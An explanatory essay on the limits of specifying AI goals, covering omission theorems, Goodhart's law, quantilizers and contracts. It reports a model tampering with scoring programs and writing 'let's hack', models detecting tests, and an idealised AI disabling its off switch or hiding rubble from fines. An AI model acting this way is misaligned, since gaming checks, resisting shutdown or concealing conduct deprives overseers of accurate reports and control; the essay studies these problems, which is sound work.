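| Specification | Harmful actions it permits | Harmless actions it forbids | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids all four harmful actions and two harmless ones | 0 | 2 | 0.31 |
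| Forbids three of the four harmful actions | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

The cautious specification prevents all harm but gets the lower score, because the ratio counts a needless prohibition and a missed danger as the same kind of error. The ratio also doesn't reflect how serious each harm is. Young sensibly advises that AI systems should recognise uncertainty about their specifications and act cautiously where it is high, and this advice doesn't depend on the theorem.

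The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, similarly holds, though without claiming a proof, that the specification problem has fundamental limits even with only one person to satisfy. Bengio and colleagues call disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but point out that institutions handle disagreement all the time, for example by voting. They regard the written principles that developers publish for their models as an emerging best practice. They also describe a difficulty that would affect any list of forbidden actions, which is that a person can split a harmful task into individually harmless steps, and some laboratory instructions serve medicine and weapons equally well.

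### Tests need specifications too

Since nobody can yet prove much about the most advanced AI systems, developers mostly test them. A test doesn't require a formal proof, but someone still has to define what counts as passing.

Suppose a model attempts ten programming tasks. It solves four, fails three, and gets full marks on the other three by tampering with the scoring program. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 40%. If she leaves those three tasks out, it is 57%, and if she accepts the marks as they stand, it is 70%. The 40% figure measures how often the model solved the task, and the 70% figure measures how often it got full marks by any means.

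METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had to make this kind of choice in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR's definition of success treated cheating.

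Tests do not always detect cheating. Bengio and colleagues cite a model that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then produced programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. The tests worked as written. The cheating was discovered because the model had described it, and a model that had not done so might have received full marks.

Testers can also deliberately try to make a system misbehave, which developers call red-teaming. This is good at finding faults: in one competition, people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems in public use. But a system may still have faults when testers find none, as compilers could when the generator stopped finding bugs in them. Advanced AI adds a problem that compilers don't have, because models can now often detect when someone is testing them, according to Bengio and colleagues. A test result then predicts everyday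 behaviour only if the model would act the same way when it believed nobody was checking, which the tester has to establish separately.

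## Deciding how complete the specification must be

Checks will find some gaps in a specification and miss others, so a designer eventually has to decide whether to use a specification she knows is incomplete. Even a small gap in the goal can do great damage, but a capable AI might be able to close some gaps itself.

### How a small omission becomes a large loss

Suppose a town has £10 million to divide between roads (x million) and clean water (y million). The true value of a split is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra million adds less than the one before, and an even split is best. The town gives the budget to an AI whose goal includes only roads, and the AI moves money from water to roads a little at a time.

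| Roads, x | Water, y | What the AI counts, ln x | True value, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

At first the AI does some good, because the town started with too little money for roads. Once x passes 8, the town is worse off than at the start, and the true value falls without limit as y approaches zero. Between the last two rows, the AI's own score rises by only 0.01 while the true value falls by 4.6.

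Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that such a collapse is unavoidable under certain conditions. In their model, people care about a list of attributes of the world, and the AI's goal covers only some of them. Whichever ones it covers, the true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name, provided that:

- More of any attribute is always better, both for people and, where its goal mentions the attribute, for the AI.
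- The attributes compete for a shared resource, such as a budget.
- For any level of true value, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The AI pushes its score as high as it can go.

The town meets these conditions if we measure roads and water on a logarithmic scale, on which y has no lowest value. The town also illustrates the proof. A split has a true value of at least 0 only if x times y is at least 1, and with a budget of 10 that limits x to about 9.9. An AI that keeps raising x has to go past this limit. In general, the AI can always beat the highest score available in any acceptable state by taking a little more from something its goal omits.

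Real systems may not meet all the theorem's conditions. If a law requires the town to spend at least £1 million on water, the AI stops at £9 million on roads and £1 million on water. The true value is then 2.20, which is worse than an even split but not catastrophic. The law's author had to know that water mattered, but not how to weigh it against roads. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the collapse comes, and many real systems stop optimising long before they reach a limit.

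Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The highest possible total is therefore 20, with each attribute at 5. If the goal covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, the AI raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the goal covered.

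A goal can also fail because it rewards something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies goals that reward a step on the way to the intended result. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points for finishing a job but then needs about 100 steps before it can start another, so it averages about 10 points per step. If the designer adds 50 points for every step on which the agent holds the necessary tool, the agent will hold the tool forever and never finish a job. In the paper's main example, waiting at the intermediate step also earns a twentieth of the final reward.

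### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply it to general-purpose AI. Developers can't fully translate what they want into a formula, and training doesn't fully satisfy the formula either, because the network can represent only some functions, the data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best possible settings. Even a perfect specification would therefore leave a difference between intended and actual behaviour.

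How much this matters depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. Suppose a developer generates candidate systems at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Each candidate's true value is between 0 and 10, with an average of 5. The score equals the true value, except that one candidate in a million has a flaw that makes its score 1,000. If she tries 100 candidates, she will almost certainly get one worth nearly 10. If she tries 10 million, about ten will have the flaw, and she will pick one of those, worth 5 on average. If the flaw also makes a system dangerous, the longer search leaves her with a dangerous system.

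Maier and colleagues draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka that distinguish three cases, depending on how common extreme errors in the score are compared with extreme true values. If extreme errors are rare enough, optimising the score keeps helping. If they are more common, the score eventually becomes useless as a guide. If they are more common still, further optimisation reduces the true value, sometimes without limit. Maier and colleagues consider this worst case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in any of the many directions that the goal leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will stop helping, they want a principled limit on it, such as stopping training early or restricting what the model can represent.

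The theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions, so calling the worst case a plausible default is a judgement. The proposed limit on optimisation is also hard to set, because people can't tell whether it comes before the breaking point unless they know where that point is. They can still judge samples of a system's behaviour without a formula for what they want, so they might notice when further optimisation starts to make things worse. That helps only if the damage is visible and reversible.

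### Why incompleteness alone does not show danger

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe. They ask whether people would find any of the highest-scoring plans unacceptable. A goal that scores every plan at twice its true value plus 3 gets most of the numbers wrong but always gives the best plan the highest score.

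They also show that if the score is never more than ε away from the true value for any available plan, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. If ε = 1 and the best plan is worth 10, a plan worth 8.5 could score 9.5 while the best plan scores 9, so the AI might choose the worse plan and lose 1.5. It can't lose more than 2, because a plan worth less than 8 always scores below 9 and the best plan scores at least 9.

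This is consistent with the omission theorem. In the town, the AI's score leaves out ln y, which falls without limit as y approaches zero, so no ε bounds the error for every split. When the law keeps y at 1 or more, ln y stays between 0 and 2.30. Adding 1.15 to the AI's score would then bring it within 1.15 of the true value for every legal split without changing the AI's choices. The loss therefore can't exceed twice 1.15, or 2.30, and is actually 1.02.

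The bound has to cover every plan the AI could choose, not only those someone has tested. If an engineer tested only splits with between £4 million and £6 million for roads, a similar adjustment would bring the score within about 0.2 of the true value, but she would have no warning of what happens at £9.999 million. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an error can look small in tests and be much larger for the plans that optimisation finds. The bound also gives little assurance if the "true value" gives too little weight to a severe outcome.

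Ordinary software often works with incomplete specifications. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that complete, static and fully formal specifications are impractical or even impossible, partly because the problem changes while engineers are solving it. The paper instead proposes "credentials", which people can extend, revise and trust to varying degrees. An incomplete specification works when engineers can find a fault and change the program. To do that with a highly capable AI, they may need it to cooperate, or at least not to stop them.

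### Getting close enough

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that designers do not need to get everything right. If an AI's fundamentals are sound, it should be able to find and repair its own faults, and eventually do as much good as an AI that was perfect from the start. For example, designers could give it a simplified decision theory that ignores exotic cases. The AI would use this theory to work out which decision theory the designers would have wanted after long thought, and then switch to it. Bostrom also thought the universe's resources were so vast that humanity could tolerate some waste. That abundance is a good reason to accept a specification that wastes 1% of what is available, but not one whose errors grow the way the town's did.

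Another way to require less is to lower the standard for success. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines success without requiring AI systems to share human values. People could meet this standard by controlling superintelligent systems and getting the work they want from them, and could then use safe, superintelligent help to meet more exacting standards. The first specification would have to cover tasks and limits instead of everything people value, though specifying the limits may involve many of the same difficulties.

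#### Leaving decision theory to the AI

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* presents Paul Christiano's argument that designers can leave decision theory to an AI. The usual recipe values possible worlds, so it depends on the disputed phrase "supposing that the agent does a". Christiano assigns the value directly to the action:

U′(a) = how good the designer would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

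As part of her reflection, she would work out what the disputed phrase should mean. Until the AI knows her conclusion, it chooses the action with the highest expected U′.

Suppose an AI facing Newcomb's problem gives a 70% probability to its designer eventually favouring evidential decision theory and a 30% probability to her favouring causal decision theory. Under evidential theory, she would rate taking one box at 10 and taking both at 2. Under causal theory, she would rate them at 5 and 6. The expected ratings are 8.5 for one box and 3.2 for both, so the AI takes one box although nobody has settled the dispute between the theories. The choice also depends on how strongly she would prefer one action to the other under each theory. If she would rate the two actions at 0 and 30 under causal theory, the expected ratings would be 7 and 10.4, and the AI would take both boxes.

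One objection is that the reflection would have to be wise enough to foresee the consequences of every action. Christiano replies that it only has to be as wise as the AI, because a consequence the AI can't anticipate couldn't guide its choice.

Christiano has a more serious reservation about how such an AI would work internally. A practical system is unlikely to evaluate every action and pick the best, since it also has to decide what to think about. Its designers might need a principle such as maximising expected utility to organise its parts, and the indirect version might not serve that purpose. He calls this the best reason to study decision theory now, but he was not convinced that it rules out delegation.

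### Errors that block their own repair

An AI that corrects its own design must rely on parts of that design that may be faulty. For example, to estimate what its designer would conclude after reflection, it needs a prior and a model of how her behaviour relates to her values. If the prior is dogmatic, the AI may never make the observation that would refute the dogma. If the model has people's values backwards, the AI would confidently expect the designer to approve of the opposite of what she wants. Making the AI more intelligent would not necessarily correct either error, because it would still reason from the same faulty assumptions.

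A goal written as a formula has a different problem. The road-building AI might understand that its designers forgot about water. But it can also predict that the corrected goal would lead it to spend £5 million on roads instead of nearly £10 million, which is a large loss by the standard of its current goal.

Decision rules are an intermediate case. Suppose an AI that uses causal decision theory expects to face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor will examine it tomorrow. Changing its rule today will cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so by causal theory the AI should become an agent that takes one box. But if the predictor examined the AI yesterday, no change today can affect what is in the box, so the AI sees no reason to change. It would therefore revise its rule only where the old rule supports the revision. An evidential theorist would say this corrects only part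 of the flaw in the original rule, while a causal theorist would deny that the rule was flawed.

The table sorts the main parts of a specification by how far a capable AI could repair errors in them without outside help.

| Part | Could the AI repair an error later? |
|---|---|
| Approximations, such as search depth | Usually, because better ones help with almost any goal |
| Prior | Often, if the evidence is safe to collect, but not if the prior rules out the truth or makes testing look fatal |
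| Decision rule | Partly, because the AI judges the new rule by the old one |
| What the goal refers to in the AI's model | Only if the AI treats its current interpretation as provisional |
| Goal written as a formula | Probably not, because a correction scores badly by the existing formula |
| Process that defines the goal | It can revise its estimate of the result, but may have no reason to revise whose judgement counts |
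| Willingness to accept correction | Probably not, and people may be unable to repair it either |

The close-enough argument is therefore much stronger for approximations and ordinary mistakes about the world than for the goal. "Sound fundamentals" must include at least the items in the lower rows of the table, which are among the hardest to specify.

Supporters of delegation can reply that people might make the same philosophical mistakes without any AI, so designers should not have to settle every puzzle first. This is a good reply if the AI defers to people and they still have time to change their minds, but a weaker one if the AI might do something irreversible before they do.

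### Accepting correction

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or switch it off. Soares and Fallenstein treat this as a design problem because an agent with an ordinary goal may have a reason to resist. Suppose an AI values finishing its task at 10 and being switched off at 0, and disabling the off switch subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. If it expects a 20% chance that its operators will press the switch, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 8 and disabling it has a value of 9. It disables the switch whenever that chance is above 10%.

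A calculation like this describes an incentive in an idealised model. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a trained system might not act on such an incentive, or might be unable to.

An obvious repair is to give the AI a value of 10 for being switched off, so that it gains nothing by disabling the switch, but the number has to be exactly right. If it were 12, the AI would gain by provoking its operators into pressing the switch. Even at exactly 10, the AI has no reason to use resources to keep the switch working. The right number also changes whenever the value the AI expects from staying on changes. A robot in an assistance game doesn't need such a number, but it defers only while it expects the person's answer to be informative.

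People could also correct the goal at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting a person see the state of the world and then change the AI's goal or switch it off. She should include in the goal the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource. For the town, this value per unit of resource is 1/x for roads and 1/y for water. At the starting split of 2 for roads and 8 for water, the values are 0.5 and 0.125, so a goal that mentions only roads is sensible for now. If she checks again when x reaches 5, she can stop the AI with a gain of 0.45. If she next checks when x is 9, the town is 0.58 worse off than at the start.

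In their model, this method guarantees improvement for a while if the AI changes the world slowly enough between checks and doesn't waste resources, meaning that it takes from water only to improve roads. Without the no-waste condition, the AI might destroy a huge amount of clean water to gain a metre of road before anyone could react. The best result the person can guarantee is then zero gain, by switching the AI off immediately. The designer still has to decide who makes the corrections, how often, and how that person can tell what the AI has changed. Tracking those changes is harder in the real world than in the model, where two numbers describe everything.

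### Limiting optimisation

If the main danger is an AI pursuing its goal to the extreme, designers could build one that optimizes less. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of plans that people trust, perhaps the plans that competent officials would produce. It ranks the plans by how well they achieve its goal, then picks one at random from the top 1% of the distribution instead of the single best plan.

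No plan is then more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the AI picked a plan from the trusted distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. If 1 in every 100,000 of the officials' plans would cause a disaster, the quantilizer causes one with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, while an AI that always took the highest-scoring plan could cause one every time.

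The result depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If the officials' plans give roads between £4 million and £6 million, with every amount equally likely, the top 1% of plans give roads about £6 million, and the true value is about 3.18. If their plans range over every possible split, the top 1% leave less than £100,000 for water, and the average true value is about −1. The first, more cautious distribution is safer mainly because the officials already knew to fund the water supply.

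The designer must also choose the percentage. A quantilizer that picks from the top one-millionth of plans may find much better ones, but it can multiply the expected harm by a million. She must also decide what counts as a plan. If the AI picks from the top 1% at each of ten successive steps, the factor could grow to 100^10, which would make the guarantee worthless. Quantilizers quantify the limit that Maier and colleagues want, but only relative to a source of plans that people already have reason to trust.

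A designer could limit what an AI may change instead of how hard it optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an AI keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and its goal values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain by its own score is a true gain. But someone has to identify the attributes to protect, and the original problem was that nobody could list them all. The restriction can also prevent useful work. With water spending fixed at £8 million, the AI can't spend more on roads, even though the town would benefit.

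### Treating the goal as an incomplete contract

Economists have long studied contracts that don't cover every situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that these gaps arise because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and writing down every possibility takes too much work. Designers leave gaps in an AI's goal for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have suggested that legal and economic research on contracts could help with AI.

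A homeowner's contract with a builder might require only that he replace the kitchen by June for £20,000. It doesn't forbid him to dump the rubble in a neighbour's garden, but the law does, and he has a reputation to protect. If he finds dangerous wiring behind a wall, trade custom is to stop and ask, and a court can decide later who pays. The homeowner can leave most things out of the contract because other people and institutions fill the gaps.

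This works with an AI only if the AI can predict what those institutions would require and has a reason to comply. A builder who would save £500 by dumping rubble has a reason not to if there is a 20% chance of a £5,000 fine, because the expected fine is £1,000. An AI that has no use for money loses nothing by being fined unless its designer puts the fine into its goal. Even then, it might gain by hiding the rubble. If hiding it cuts the chance of a fine to 5%, the expected fine falls to £250, which is less than the £500 saved by dumping.

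The designer has to choose which institutions count, since laws and customs differ between countries and sometimes conflict. She also has to decide what the AI should do in a new case that no one has ruled on yet. A court may take a year to settle one dispute, and an AI that makes thousands of decisions a day could use the same gap in the rules many times before then. She could tell it to stop and ask whenever no rule clearly applies, but she would have to decide how unclear the rules must be before it stops.
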